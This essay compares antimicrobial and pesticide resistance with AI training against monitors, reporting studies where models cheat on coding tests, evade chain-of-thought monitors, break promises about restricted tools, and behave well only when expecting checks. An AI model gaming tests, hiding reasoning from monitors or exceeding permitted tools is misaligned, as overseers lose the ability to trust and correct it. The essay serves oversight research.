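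Getting past two checks at once is rare in training, in something like the way double mutants are rare in bacteria, only if getting past one check brings no extra reward. That depends on how the developer sets the penalties. Suppose a model gets past each of two checks 1% of the time, independently. If each check carries its own penalty, an answer that gets past one check receives more reward than one that both checks flag, and training can reinforce it. If a single penalty applies whenever either check flags an answer, only one answer in 10,000 escapes it. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the pressure to get past either check is then about 100 times weaker than with separate penalties.

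### Where reinforcement learning still resembles selection

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only answers that the model has sampled, except where a probe's score goes straight into the loss. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way around this. The developers wanted their language model to admit when it didn't know an answer, but it rarely did so at first. They therefore fine-tuned it on examples, about two-thirds of which were such admissions, and only then used reinforcement learning to reward them.

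The same team borrowed an equation from population genetics to predict which behaviours would spread under GRPO:

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

Here π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, and L is its log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)). The behaviour's advantage, g, is how far its reward exceeds that of the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group. The constant κη describes the training recipe, and the team fitted it on a single run. A matching equation for rewards predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a prediction based only on the model's best result in several attempts. The equation for behaviours also predicted whether specific misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different rewards, though the report's examples are mild, such as unnecessary formatting.

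In the simplest genetic models, the log-odds of a favoured variant rise at a constant rate, no matter how rare it is. A rare behaviour gains much more slowly in Reflection AI's equation. The table shows how long a behaviour would take to reach half of all answers under each rule if g stays constant. Times are scaled so that the time from a starting share of 10% is 1.

| Starting share | Simple genetic model | Equation for GRPO |
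|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.1% | 3.1 | 76 |

The invented example in earlier sections follows the simple genetic rule, so it may exaggerate how quickly rare cheating spreads. In that example, an independent second check made unflagged cheats ten times rarer but only about doubled the time they took to overtake honest answers. Under the GRPO equation, the delay would be about eight times as long, which strengthens the case for combining checks.

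### Copying a model and starting again

AI developers can copy a model, train each copy differently and keep the one that turns out best, which a hospital cannot do with a patient's infection. Developers also save a model's weights at intervals, so they can compare versions, rerun part of the training or go back to an earlier version. They can delete a bad model as long as nobody has released it or trained another model on its answers, whereas a resistant strain may already have spread to other patients by the time a doctor identifies it.

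An experiment by Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, suggests that once a model has learned to cheat, it can help to restart training from the original weights. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on programming tasks whose tests had loopholes. In one run, they started from a model that had already learned to cheat, then repaired the loopholes as training continued. Cheating on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two updates. But on new tasks that still had loopholes, the finished model cheated in 85.7% of its attempts. Another run started from the original weights and used the same repairs throughout, and the resulting model never cheated on the new tasks.

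Going back to clean weights looks much safer than trying to fix a model that has learned to cheat. But the evidence is only one run of each kind, and the run that tried to fix the model was shorter.

Developers still have to know how far back to go. In the run without any countermeasures, cheating stayed low for about 50 updates and then surged. A version saved shortly before the surge might look clean but already contain the beginnings of the problem. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out that the chance of success on the next attempt depends on how far back developers go and how much they learn about what went wrong. If they restore the old weights but keep the same reward, the same pressure returns. If they keep restarting until a test passes, they begin to select for models that pass the test, as they do when they discard failed models.

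### Training as selective breeding

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers natural selection a relatively weak analogy for AI training because developers can deliberately shape the training process. He prefers the analogy of animal breeding, and thinks humans bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly, at least within the range of present human behaviour. Dogs are an encouraging example, since people bred them to live with humans and most breeds rarely attack anyone unprompted.

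Developers also have some advantages over breeders. A breeder has to wait for useful variation to appear, while each training update adjusts the whole model. A language model can also represent ideas such as honesty, whereas a dog's genome contains no concept of what people want from a dog. Representing an idea doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it.

The usual reply is that breeders also get traits they never tested for. Soubki and colleagues quote Darwin's warning that a person who selects for one peculiarity "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure". They also describe the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. He selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

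The same thing happens in training. Soubki and colleagues rewarded a small model only for correct answers to arithmetic word problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activations. In general, features that initially accompanied correct answers grew stronger and those that accompanied wrong answers grew weaker, mostly in the first five updates. Reflection AI trained its model on tasks that sometimes required follow-up questions, and the model unexpectedly began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. The developers noticed and added penalties that reduced the problem.

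A trait that nobody is looking for is harder to correct. Tigers look bright orange to humans, but their camouflage evolved to hide them from prey such as deer, which have trouble telling orange from green. Similarly, a model trained against a monitor may improve only in ways the monitor can detect.

How much this matters depends on how many ways a model can go wrong that no check would detect. Breeders start with an animal whose traits they know fairly well, while developers know much less about what goes on inside a language model. Neural networks do tend to learn simple rules that fit their training data, which makes many strange outcomes unlikely. But the simplest rule may still be wrong, for example if pleasing the grader is simpler than being honest.

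### Models that can reason about a check

A bacterium survives a drug because it happens to carry the right gene, but a language model may be able to work out that a check exists and what would satisfy it. If so, a single habit of finding out what graders reward could help it pass many checks, including new ones. This would weaken the case for combining or rotating checks, since both depend on the checks having different weaknesses.

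*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) offers some evidence that such a habit can grow. The researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. This suggests that attention to the grader can increase even when no safety check is part of the reward, though it does not show that the models would evade a safety check. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that reasoning about reward can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training tasks are varied enough.

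Awareness and ordinary selection are hard to tell apart from results. When Lu and colleagues penalised reasoning that a monitor flagged, the monitor's detection rate fell below 1% after 67 updates. The share of passing answers whose code matched the written reasoning fell from 96.8% to 32.2%. A model that understood the monitor could produce this pattern, but so could one that merely repeated whatever had earned a reward.

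Reasoning can become uninformative even when no monitor takes part in training. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on three tasks with rewards that contradicted the developer's intention. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but training rewarded answers that exceeded it. Training neither rewarded nor penalised the reasoning. On average, the models earned the wrong reward in 87% of their answers, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. A monitor that read the reasoning behind the 87% flagged only 18% of those answers. In the word-limit task, the reasoning was mostly about keeping within the limit.

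This is a problem for the comparison with antibiotics, because the monitor exerted no selection pressure. The reward for the answer caused the trouble, so developers who kept every monitor out of training would have had it too.

Because models understand language, they also allow a remedy that has no medical counterpart. Yan and Hewitt gave another language model a selection of answers and their rewards, and asked it to infer what the reward favoured. They then trained the original model again, with the inferred description in half of the prompts, so that it would learn to mention the real objective in its reasoning. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, but the models still earned the wrong reward in 79% of their answers, and the monitor raised more false alarms about correctly trained models.

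### Removing the reason to cheat

Vaccines and clean water reduce the need for antibiotics by preventing infections, which also spares patients' harmless gut bacteria from exposure to the drugs. Even influenza vaccines can help, because doctors sometimes prescribe antibiotics for viral illnesses or for the bacterial infections that follow them. Another inference is that the equivalent in AI training would be to remove the incentive to cheat, so that a model gains nothing by evading a check.

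Developers can use the framework from Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) to judge before training whether a reward will encourage concealment. Under it, rewards on the chain of thought that conflict with the reward for the answer make the reasoning less informative. Orthogonal rewards are unrelated to the reward for the answer and should do no harm. The abstract quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* adds aligned rewards, which favour the same behaviour as the reward for the answer and should make the reasoning more informative. Kaufmann and colleagues also found conflicting rewards difficult to optimise.

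A penalty for reasoning about cheating conflicts with tests that reward cheating, because a model scores highest by cheating without revealing it. A reward for readable reasoning is probably close to orthogonal to those tests, as the post suggests. If the developer repairs the tests so that cheats fail, the conflict goes away and the same penalty may become harmless. Yan and Hewitt's results add the condition that the reward for the answer must also match what the prompt asks for.

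Lu and colleagues tested repair directly. When their detector found a cheat, the model kept its reward for that answer, but another language model tried to repair the task. The repair took effect only if it left the task's instructions unchanged, made the cheat fail and still let a known good solution pass. The table compares this with other responses to cheating, using new tasks that nobody had repaired.

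| Response during training | Attempts that cheated on new tasks | New tasks solved in at least one of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 22% |
| Penalise answers flagged by a monitor that reads the reasoning and code | 87% | 24% |
| Penalise answers flagged by running the code | 0% | 38% |
| Stop using the task | 89% | 22% |
| Leave flagged answers out of the update | 0.1% | 40% |
| Repair the task | 0% | 47% |

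Repair reduced cheating during training from 36.9% to 0.06%, but two other methods that used the same detector also nearly eliminated it. The model learned more with repair. The penalty based on running the code gave no reward to some correct but slow solutions, while leaving out flagged answers wasted some of the hardest tasks. Dropping tasks failed badly because false alarms accumulated, and only 5 of the 256 tasks were left after 55 updates. The researchers appear to have run each method once, so the table does not show how much the results vary between runs.

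Lu and colleagues also prove that their method gives the model no incentive to hide a cheat at the update in which it occurs, but the proof does not cover the whole training run. A cheat that the detector misses triggers no repair and keeps earning its reward, so over many updates, training can still favor cheats that evade the detector. Vaccines against pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia, have a similar weakness. They cover only some strains, and other strains have become more common since the vaccines were introduced.

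Many tasks need repair. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) found that AI models could exploit 323 of 1,968 tasks in five collections used to test agents. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write wrong solutions that would pass the tests of 49 programming tasks. One model succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and a stronger one on 57.8%, so next year's models may be able to exploit a task that looks sound today. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, repairing individual tasks only before training fixed nine of the 256 and did not reduce cheating.

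Repairs can also introduce new errors. Rajan found that 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model rejected the correct solution. A language model acting as judge reported seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but only one was. Running every new test against both the correct and the wrong solution worked much better, producing verified tests for 290 of 324 wrong solutions in one training set. This safeguard can be used for many programming tasks because they have a correct solution to compare with, but many questions about honesty or intent have none.

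### Whether the mechanism has to match

Defenders of the comparison can concede most of these differences. The Price equation holds for any process that makes some answers more probable and others less, whether the cause is death, breeding or a gradient. Reflection AI's equation has a different form from the simplest ones in genetics, but it uses the same two measurements: how common a behaviour is at the start and how much advantage the reward gives it. The repair experiment also fits this account, because repairing a test removes the advantage of cheating.

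A comparison can therefore identify the right variables even if it is wrong about the mechanism, but it cannot supply their values. The mutation rates behind tuberculosis treatment, the six-week cycles in intensive care and the curve relating resistance to dose all depend on biological details that training lacks. A model's awareness of its checks challenges this defence of the comparison more than the use of gradients in training does, because a model that learned about a new check could change its behaviour before training had rewarded it for doing so.

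The two measurements are also harder to make for evasion than for ordinary faults. Reflection AI needed only a few dozen groups of scored answers before training, because its graders could recognise the behaviour they were counting. Counting evasion requires hidden tests or careful human review. If evasion occurred in one answer in 10,000, a sample of that size would probably contain no examples.

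## Can several checks be defeated one at a time?

A combination of checks is hard to beat only if getting past one of them brings little benefit while the others still work. Tuberculosis treatment meets this condition. Whether a set of AI checks meets it depends partly on how the developer combines several flags into one penalty.

### Summed penalties and any-flag penalties

Suppose a cheat earns 1 point, and two checks each fire independently on 90% of cheats. The developer could subtract 1 point for each check that fires (summed penalties), or 2 points if at least one check fires (an any-flag penalty).

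| Checks that fire | Share of cheats | Reward with summed penalties | Reward with an any-flag penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 81% | −1 | −1 |
| Only one | 18% | 0 | −1 |
| Neither | 1% | 1 | 1 |

On average, a cheat earns −0.8 with summed penalties and −0.98 with the any-flag penalty. Now suppose the model finds cheats that the first check never flags. These earn an average of 0.1 with summed penalties and −0.8 with the any-flag penalty, while an honest attempt that fails the tests earns 0. With summed penalties, the new cheats therefore score higher than honest attempts on problems the model can't solve, so training will make them more common. The model then has many more chances to find cheats that also get past the second check. With the any-flag penalty, the new cheats still score far below an honest failure, so training keeps making them rarer.

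This is why the any-flag penalty resembles combination therapy more closely than summed penalties do. A bacterium that resists one of two drugs gains almost nothing, because the other drug still kills it. Summed penalties are more like two weak drugs whose effects add up, so resistance to either one lets the bacterium start growing again.

A little algebra shows what the protection depends on. If the checks miss shares m₁ and m₂ of cheats, the average reward for cheating is

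m₁ + m₂ − 1 with summed penalties

2m₁m₂ − 1 with the any-flag penalty

Raising m₁ slightly has 2m₂ times as much effect on the reward under the any-flag penalty as under summed penalties. If the second check misses 10% of cheats, the incentive to get past the first is a fifth as strong as under summed penalties, and if it misses 1%, a fiftieth as strong. If it misses half, the any-flag penalty gives no advantage. But once the first check has failed completely, the incentive to get past the second is twice as strong as under summed penalties.

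The checks that provide this protection also raise false alarms. Suppose each check wrongly flags 5% of honest answers, again independently. The last column of the next table shows how much an average honest answer loses.

| Penalty | Cheat, both checks working | Cheat, first check defeated | Loss to an honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for each check that fires | −0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 points if either fires | −0.98 | −0.80 | 0.20 |
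| 1.2 points if either fires | −0.19 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2 points only if both fire | −0.62 | 1.00 | 0.005 |

Most of the extra loss comes from the size of the penalty, so a developer can reduce that loss by lowering the penalty. The penalty must still exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11 points, for cheating to score below an honest failure after one check has failed. A penalty of 1.2 is only slightly above this threshold, so if the second check's detection rate fell from 90% to 80%, cheating would again score higher than an honest failure. Penalising only answers that both checks flag would nearly eliminate the loss to honest answers from false alarms, but the model could then escape the penalty by defeating just one check.

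### Places that only one drug reaches

Even well-chosen drugs can fail in combination if they don't reach the same parts of the body. Moreno-Gamez and colleagues (2015) modelled an infection in which each drug penetrates some tissues better than others, leaving compartments where only one drug works. They found that even very small such compartments greatly increased the risk of resistance to both drugs.

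The earlier double-mutant calculation, in which each resistance mutation arises once in 100 million divisions, assumed that both drugs reach every bacterium. Suppose instead that only drug A reaches a pocket holding a million of the infection's billion bacteria, and that bacteria resistant to A have taken over the pocket. They divide about a million times each generation, so after about 100 generations we would expect one bacterium that also resists B. It can then spread to tissues that both drugs reach. *Competing evolutionary paths in growing populations* models a related case, a "sanctuary" where drug levels are so low that cells keep dividing and can acquire mutations before they migrate.

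How often this happens in patients is less certain. *The within-host evolution of antimicrobial resistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis* describes research showing that some tuberculosis lesions receive an effective concentration of only one drug. But in patients whose second-line treatment for multidrug-resistant tuberculosis had failed, Dheda and colleagues found this in only a minority of lesions. Resistance levels were higher where several drugs were present at low concentrations. Uniformly weak treatment may therefore matter more than uneven coverage, at least at that stage of the disease.

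With HIV drugs, the same problem can arise over time as well as in space, because missed doses can leave one drug working alone. *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* compares models of both explanations. Gaps in drug coverage over time explain the order in which mutations appear, but not resistance that emerges after years of treatment. Gaps in coverage across the body explain why resistance to some drugs keeps developing step by step. Neither model explains all the data, and according to the paper, uneven drug levels can cause resistance but aren't necessarily what causes it in patients.

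Uneven coverage is also easy to create in AI training, though this parallel is an inference. A developer might run a monitor that needs little compute on every answer and one that needs more on most of them, or use a probe that works only on shorter texts. Suppose 10% of answers face only the first check, with the same 2-point penalty. On those answers, defeating it raises the average reward for cheating from −0.8 to 1, a gain of 1.8 points. On the other 90%, which face both checks, the gain is 0.18. Averaged over all answers, the incentive to defeat the first check is 0.34 points, almost double what it would be with full coverage. More than half of that incentive comes from the 10% of answers that face only one check.

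### Tolerance that buys time for resistance

Bacteria can also survive a combination without resisting either drug. Unlike resistant bacteria, tolerant bacteria don't grow while the drug is present, but they take much longer to die, often because they are dormant or slow to start dividing. Many antibiotics kill dormant cells poorly, so one change that makes cells dormant can protect them against several drugs.

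*Evolution of Antibiotic Tolerance Shapes Resistance Development in Chronic Pseudomonas aeruginosa Infections* describes an experiment in which *Pseudomonas* was repeatedly treated with tobramycin and ciprofloxacin together, at doses used in patients. After only seven to nine rounds, the treatment was 10,000 to 100,000 times less effective at killing the bacteria. Every lineage had become highly tolerant of both drugs, but none had developed much resistance to either. The bacteria now took about three hours to start growing, which matched the length of each treatment.

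Tolerance matters for combinations because it gives resistance more time to appear. Liu and colleagues (2020) followed *Staphylococcus aureus* in patients taking drug combinations. Mutations for tolerance emerged quickly, and resistance followed despite the combination. Laboratory experiments on the patients' strains confirmed that tolerance helped resistance evolve.

An example with invented numbers shows one way this can happen. Suppose an infection contains 100 bacteria that already resist drug B, and drug A normally kills all but one in 10,000 bacteria. The chance that any of the 100 survive drug A is about 1%. If the population is tolerant of A, so that A kills only 90%, about ten of the 100 survive. Drug B kills the susceptible bacteria around them, and the infection can grow back from the bacteria that resist B.

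*Evolution of Bacterial Tolerance Under Antibiotic Treatment* (Sulaiman and Lam, 2021) reviews laboratory studies and concludes that tolerance often promotes resistance. Tolerance evolves rapidly under frequent, intermittent treatment, but tends to be specific to the treatment conditions. According to *Bacteria under antibiotic attack*, high concentrations probably favour tolerance when bacteria have little opportunity to grow, while moderate concentrations and plentiful nutrients favour resistance. So a higher dose can change how the bacteria survive. *Modulating the evolutionary trajectory of tolerance using antibiotics with different metabolic dependencies* found that cycling drugs delayed tolerance only when drugs that depend strongly on the bacteria's metabolism were alternated with drugs that depend on it weakly.

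The nearest AI counterpart is a tendency to misbehave that rarely shows while the checks are running, so there is little to penalize. The tendency could resurface when fewer checks are in use. The parallel is loose because surviving a treatment lets tolerant bacteria multiply before the next one, whereas training doesn't strengthen a dormant tendency merely for being absent from the model's answers.

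### One-toxin plants beside two-toxin plants

Seed companies have responded to insect resistance with "pyramids", Bt crops that produce two or more toxins against the same pest. Zhao and colleagues (2005) tested whether it is safe to grow them near older crops that produce only one. In a greenhouse, they exposed diamondback moths to broccoli plants that made one of two Bt toxins or both. When one-toxin and two-toxin plants grew together, both kinds failed to control the moths after about two dozen generations. Among moths exposed only to two-toxin plants, few or none could survive on any of the Bt plants.

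The one-toxin plants let moths develop resistance to one toxin at a time. A moth that resisted one toxin survived on these plants and passed on its resistance. On two-toxin plants, the other toxin would have killed it. *Evolution of Asian Corn Borer Resistance to Bt Toxins* lists the absence of one-toxin plants among the five most important conditions for a lasting pyramid. The list also includes the refuges and recessive resistance that help one-toxin crops last, and the absence of cross-resistance between the toxins. *Next‐generation transgenic cotton* adds that some toxins interfere with each other, which also weakens a pyramid.

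Insects can already have resistance from an older crop when they encounter one with several toxins. In *Resistance to dual-gene Bt maize in Spodoptera frugiperda*, Santos-Amaya, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) began with fall armyworms that resisted one type of Bt maize. After ten generations of selection on maize with two other toxins, the larvae could complete their life cycle on it, though they remained susceptible to a toxin used in other Bt maize. In *Multi-Toxin Resistance Enables Pink Bollworm Survival on Pyramided Bt Cotton*, Fabrick, Unnithan and colleagues (2015) used two rounds of laboratory selection to make pink bollworms at least 18,000 times as resistant to one toxin. They also showed that insects resistant to both toxins could survive on two-toxin cotton.

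AI developers may create similar stepping stones when they reuse models. If a new model starts from the weights of one that learned to get past an old monitor, or trains on that model's answers, it may inherit the ability. If it does, a developer who adds a second monitor will rely almost entirely on that one from the start, even though both are running.

Models can also combine separate defences more easily than insects can. Resistance to each toxin may arise in different insects, which must then mate before offspring can inherit both. In a training run, every update changes the same set of parameters, so the model can learn to get past one check on some answers and another check on others without that delay. This is a drawback of choosing one check at random for each answer. With a 2-point penalty, a cheat initially earns −0.8 on average, and defeating the first check raises this to 0.1,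 the same figures as for summed penalties.

However, defeating the parts of a combination separately does not always defeat the combination. In *The evolution of resistance to synergistic multi‐drug combinations*, Lozano‐Huntelman, Bullivant and colleagues (2023) evolved resistant strains of *Staphylococcus epidermidis*, a common skin bacterium. Strains resistant to one antibiotic in a combination did not always survive the combination. Strains that evolved resistance to four highly synergistic combinations, in which the drugs strengthen each other's effects, were not resistant to every drug in them.

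Jahn, Simon and colleagues (2021) ran a larger comparison in *Compatibility of Evolutionary Responses to Constituent Antibiotics Drive Resistance Evolution*, using 22 antibiotics and 33 pairs, with eight lineages of *E. coli* for each. Combining drugs significantly limited new resistance, but some pairs did much better than others, and the pairs' measured features poorly predicted which ones would. For AI, this suggests testing particular combinations of checks in training, because a developer may be unable to predict how checks will perform together from how each performs alone.

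### One defence against everything

Weeds can survive a mixture of herbicides without evolving a separate defence against each. Some have specialist resistance, usually a change in the molecule that one type of herbicide targets. Others have generalist resistance, such as a faster metabolism that breaks down many herbicides before they do much damage.

*Evolution of generalist resistance to herbicide mixtures reveals a trade-off* examines this at a national scale in blackgrass, a major weed of cereal crops. Greater use of herbicide mixtures was associated with less specialist resistance but more generalist resistance, through a mechanism linked to faster metabolism. The mixtures seem to have suppressed specialists, as the double-mutant argument predicts, but favoured generalists, to which the argument doesn't apply.

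This is an association between past herbicide use and resistance, so other differences in field management could explain part of it. An experiment on fungi supports a causal explanation. In *Are Efficient-Dose Mixtures a Solution to Reduce Fungicide Load*, lines of a wheat-infecting fungus that evolved under mixtures often resisted a wider range of fungicides than lines exposed to only one, though their resistance was weaker. Many also grew on a compound used as an indicator of general drug resistance. The results do not rule out that some lines had several specialist defences rather than general resistance.

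*From knowledge to action*, a review of herbicide resistance, gives an example with two herbicides. For each herbicide, one plant in 100,000 has a specialist mutation that protects against it, and one in ten billion has both mutations. Suppose, in addition, that one plant in a million has a generalist defence that works against either herbicide. If a farmer uses one herbicide, specialists outnumber generalists among the survivors by ten to one. If the farmer uses both, generalists outnumber double specialists by 10,000 to one. The mixture still leaves about a tenth as many survivors as a single herbicide would, but nearly all of them have the kind of resistance that will probably also protect against the next herbicide.

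### Models that work out what the grader wants

In AI, the equivalent of a specialist would be a trick that gets past one check, and the equivalent of a generalist would be reward-seeking, the habit described earlier of finding out what graders reward. A grader here is whatever scores or oversees the model, including a monitor. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, whose framework Apollo Research published in December 2026, predict that if total computing stays fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. The herbicide study found a similar pattern, but linking the two is an inference.

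An invented example shows why it matters that the total amount of computing is fixed. Suppose a developer divides 20 updates equally among several training environments. In each environment, a local trick starts at odds of 1 to 100 against ordinary answers, and a general habit starts at odds of 1 to 1,000,000. Each update in an environment doubles the odds of that environment's local trick, and doubles the odds of the general habit in every environment.

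| Environments | Updates in each | Final odds of a local trick | Final odds of the general habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | about 10,000 to 1 | about 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 10 | about 10 to 1 | about 1 to 1 |
| 4 | 5 | about 1 to 3 | about 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 to 25 | about 1 to 1 |

More variety doesn't strengthen the general habit itself in this example, but it gives each local trick less time to spread. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the boundary beyond which reward-seeking wins is nearly a straight line on a log-log graph, so each tenfold cut in reward-seeking's starting share means variety must increase by a roughly constant factor for reward-seeking to still win.

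Both models assume that the general habit transfers perfectly from one environment to another. Other general skills, such as arithmetic, also transfer well, so varied training favours many skills that developers want too. The prediction is about varied tasks rather than the number of checks, but more checks might have a similar effect if tricks against each one have to be learned separately. An any-flag penalty could strengthen that effect, because a trick against a single check would earn almost no reward, while a strategy that satisfies all of them would still earn the full reward.

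The evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking comes mainly from the study of OpenAI's o3 mentioned earlier. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, explain how they measured it. They trained two copies of the same model on made-up documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that its grader preferred some feature f and that another authority, such as its users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

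grader gap = how often f appears when the grader prefers it − how often f appears when the other authority prefers it

A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero. Using two copies matters because documents about a style of code, for example, might make a model use that style more often regardless of who was said to prefer it.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a version of o3 from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In tests of coding style, the gap between the grader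 and other authorities also tended to grow during training, while gaps between two other authorities changed comparatively little.

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. Most of the gap therefore comes from its better behaviour when it believed the grader wanted honesty. That improvement is good news, but it may not last if the grader stops wanting honesty or the model stops believing that it does.

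The researchers checked their method on models whose preferences they knew. Other researchers had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flawed rewards. Its average gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A similar version of the model Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which matched its trainers' impression that it had learned to exploit flawed rewards less thoroughly.

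The trend in o3 may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was one person's project during a training course, and o3 and Olmo 3 differ in many ways, but the result is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking.

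Reward-seeking also differs from herbicide metabolism in that a reward-seeking model may do exactly what its developers want for as long as it expects to be checked, whereas a weed with generalist resistance keeps growing after treatment. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could rig its programming tests but decides not to because a grader would probably notice. The checks have not failed in this case, because there was no cheating to flag. Meinke, one of the researchers on the o3 study, expects such models to misbehave once they predict that graders are absent, exploitable or imperfect. Adding checks may therefore improve behaviour during training without changing the model's underlying motive.

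Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a less dramatic version of the worry. Fitness-seeking models may try to do well only in ways that someone can check, so their work on hard-to-judge problems could look good but be poor. The post also describes an advantage, which is that developers could redirect a reward-seeking model with a small amount of training on better rewards. A monitor that is itself a reward-seeking model has no obvious reason to collude with the model it watches. Both points suggest that combining checks could work well against reward-seeking while the checks are good and in use.

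### Experiments that would settle it

Developers could test how far to trust combinations of checks by training many copies of a small model while varying the number of checks, how much their misses overlap and how the reward combines them. Overlap needs a separate comparison because similar guard models can miss nearly the same things. The runs should use the same amount of computing, and false alarms should penalize honest answers by the same amount in each. Otherwise, a rule for combining checks could appear better just because its penalty was heavier.

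One design would compare a single check with sets of two and four checks that have either low or high overlap. Each set would be scored in three ways, by adding up the checks' penalties, by applying a penalty if any check flags the answer, or by using one randomly chosen check per answer. Including the single check, that makes 13 kinds of run. A held-out check of a different type, or preferably a set of hidden tests, would measure how much cheating remained. The developer would also record how often each training check flagged the cheats that the hidden tests exposed.

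If the model defeats checks one at a time, the checks should stop firing one after another under summed penalties and random choice. Under the any-flag penalty, checks with little overlap should keep working much longer. If a general strategy for defeating checks is the bigger danger, runs with more checks should look cleaner during training but have a larger grader gap afterwards. Models from those runs should also behave worse in tests where they believe nobody is checking.

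Researchers would need to repeat each kind of run many times, because the random seed alone can decide the outcome, as it did in Zhou and Tao's experiment. Suppose half the runs end in widespread cheating under one rule and a quarter do under another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need nearly 60 runs under each rule. If only a tenth of the runs ended that way under the better rule, about 20 under each would be enough.

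## Does evasion fade when a check is withdrawn?

Developers combine checks to stop evasion from starting, but rotating or resting a check also assumes that evasion will disappear once it is no longer rewarded. With antibiotics, whether resistance disappears depends on its fitness cost, the disadvantage it brings when the drug is absent. Several countries have withdrawn or sharply restricted a drug, after which resistance sometimes disappeared and sometimes did not change at all.

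### How fast a fitness cost removes resistance

Suppose that in each generation without the drug, resistant bacteria leave a fraction s fewer descendants than susceptible ones. If R and S are the numbers of resistant and susceptible bacteria, then after t generations

R/S = (R₀/S₀) × (1 − s)ᵗ

When resistant bacteria fall from 50% of the population to 5%, the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria falls from 1 to 1/19. This takes ln 19 / −ln(1 − s) generations, where s is the fraction by which resistance reduces reproduction per generation. That is 293 generations if the reduction is 1% and 28 if it is 10%. If resistance doesn't reduce reproduction, the ratio never changes.

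Melnyk, Wong and Kassen (2014), in *The fitness costs of antibiotic resistance mutations*, pooled laboratory competitions for 179 resistance mutations and found a mean relative fitness of 0.88, meaning that the average resistant strain doubles 0.88 times for each doubling of its susceptible competitor. The ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria then falls by about 8% per generation, so the resistant share takes about 35 generations to drop from 50% to 5%. Some mutations, however, reduce fitness little or not at all. *Ecology-based approach to predict no-effect antibiotic concentrations*, which compiles 220 records of fitness reductions from 82 studies, reports that resistance carried on plasmids reduces fitness less than resistance in the chromosome.

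The formula also applies only if some susceptible bacteria survived treatment. MacLean and Vogwill (2014) point out in *Limits to compensatory adaptation and the persistence of antibiotic resistance* that a few are enough. They estimate that a chromosomal resistance mutation reduces fitness by about 20% on average. With that disadvantage, even if only one survivor in 10,000 is susceptible, the susceptible bacteria outnumber the resistant ones after about 41 generations. If none survive, susceptibility can return only through a mutation that exactly undoes the resistance. In a population of a million bacteria, they expect one such mutation every 10,000 generations, and most of those die out by chance.

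### What happened when countries stopped using a drug

In October 2004, Kronoberg County in Sweden began a two-year experiment in which doctors cut their use of trimethoprim, a drug for urinary infections, by 85%. Resistance in *E. coli* fell slightly there and rose slightly in a neighbouring county that made no such cut, according to *Drug resistance reversal* (Pennings, 2026). *Molecular Characterisation of Trimethoprim Resistance in Escherichia coli and Klebsiella pneumoniae* (Brolund, Sundqvist and colleagues, 2010) compared 320 resistant *E. coli* samples from before, during and near the end of the experiment and found no change in the mix of resistance genes.

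British doctors cut their sulphonamide prescriptions even more, by about 98% during the 1990s. Bean, Livermore and colleagues tested *E. coli* from urinary samples at a London hospital and found slightly more sulphonamide resistance in 2004 than in 1991 (*Resistance among Escherichia coli to sulphonamides and other antimicrobials now little used*, 2005). But resistance to two other little-used drugs, chloramphenicol and kanamycin, had declined since 1999.

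Finland had more success. After national advice to use fewer macrolides, a class that includes erythromycin, consumption fell by about 40% in a year. In *The effect of changes in the consumption of macrolide antibiotics*, Seppälä, Klaukka and colleagues (1997) tested more than 39,000 samples of group A streptococci, which cause sore throats, and found that erythromycin resistance had roughly halved by 1996. Pennings puts the peak in resistance at 19% in 1993, a year after consumption dropped. There was no comparison group in which prescribing continued at the earlier rate, so other changes may have contributed to the decline.

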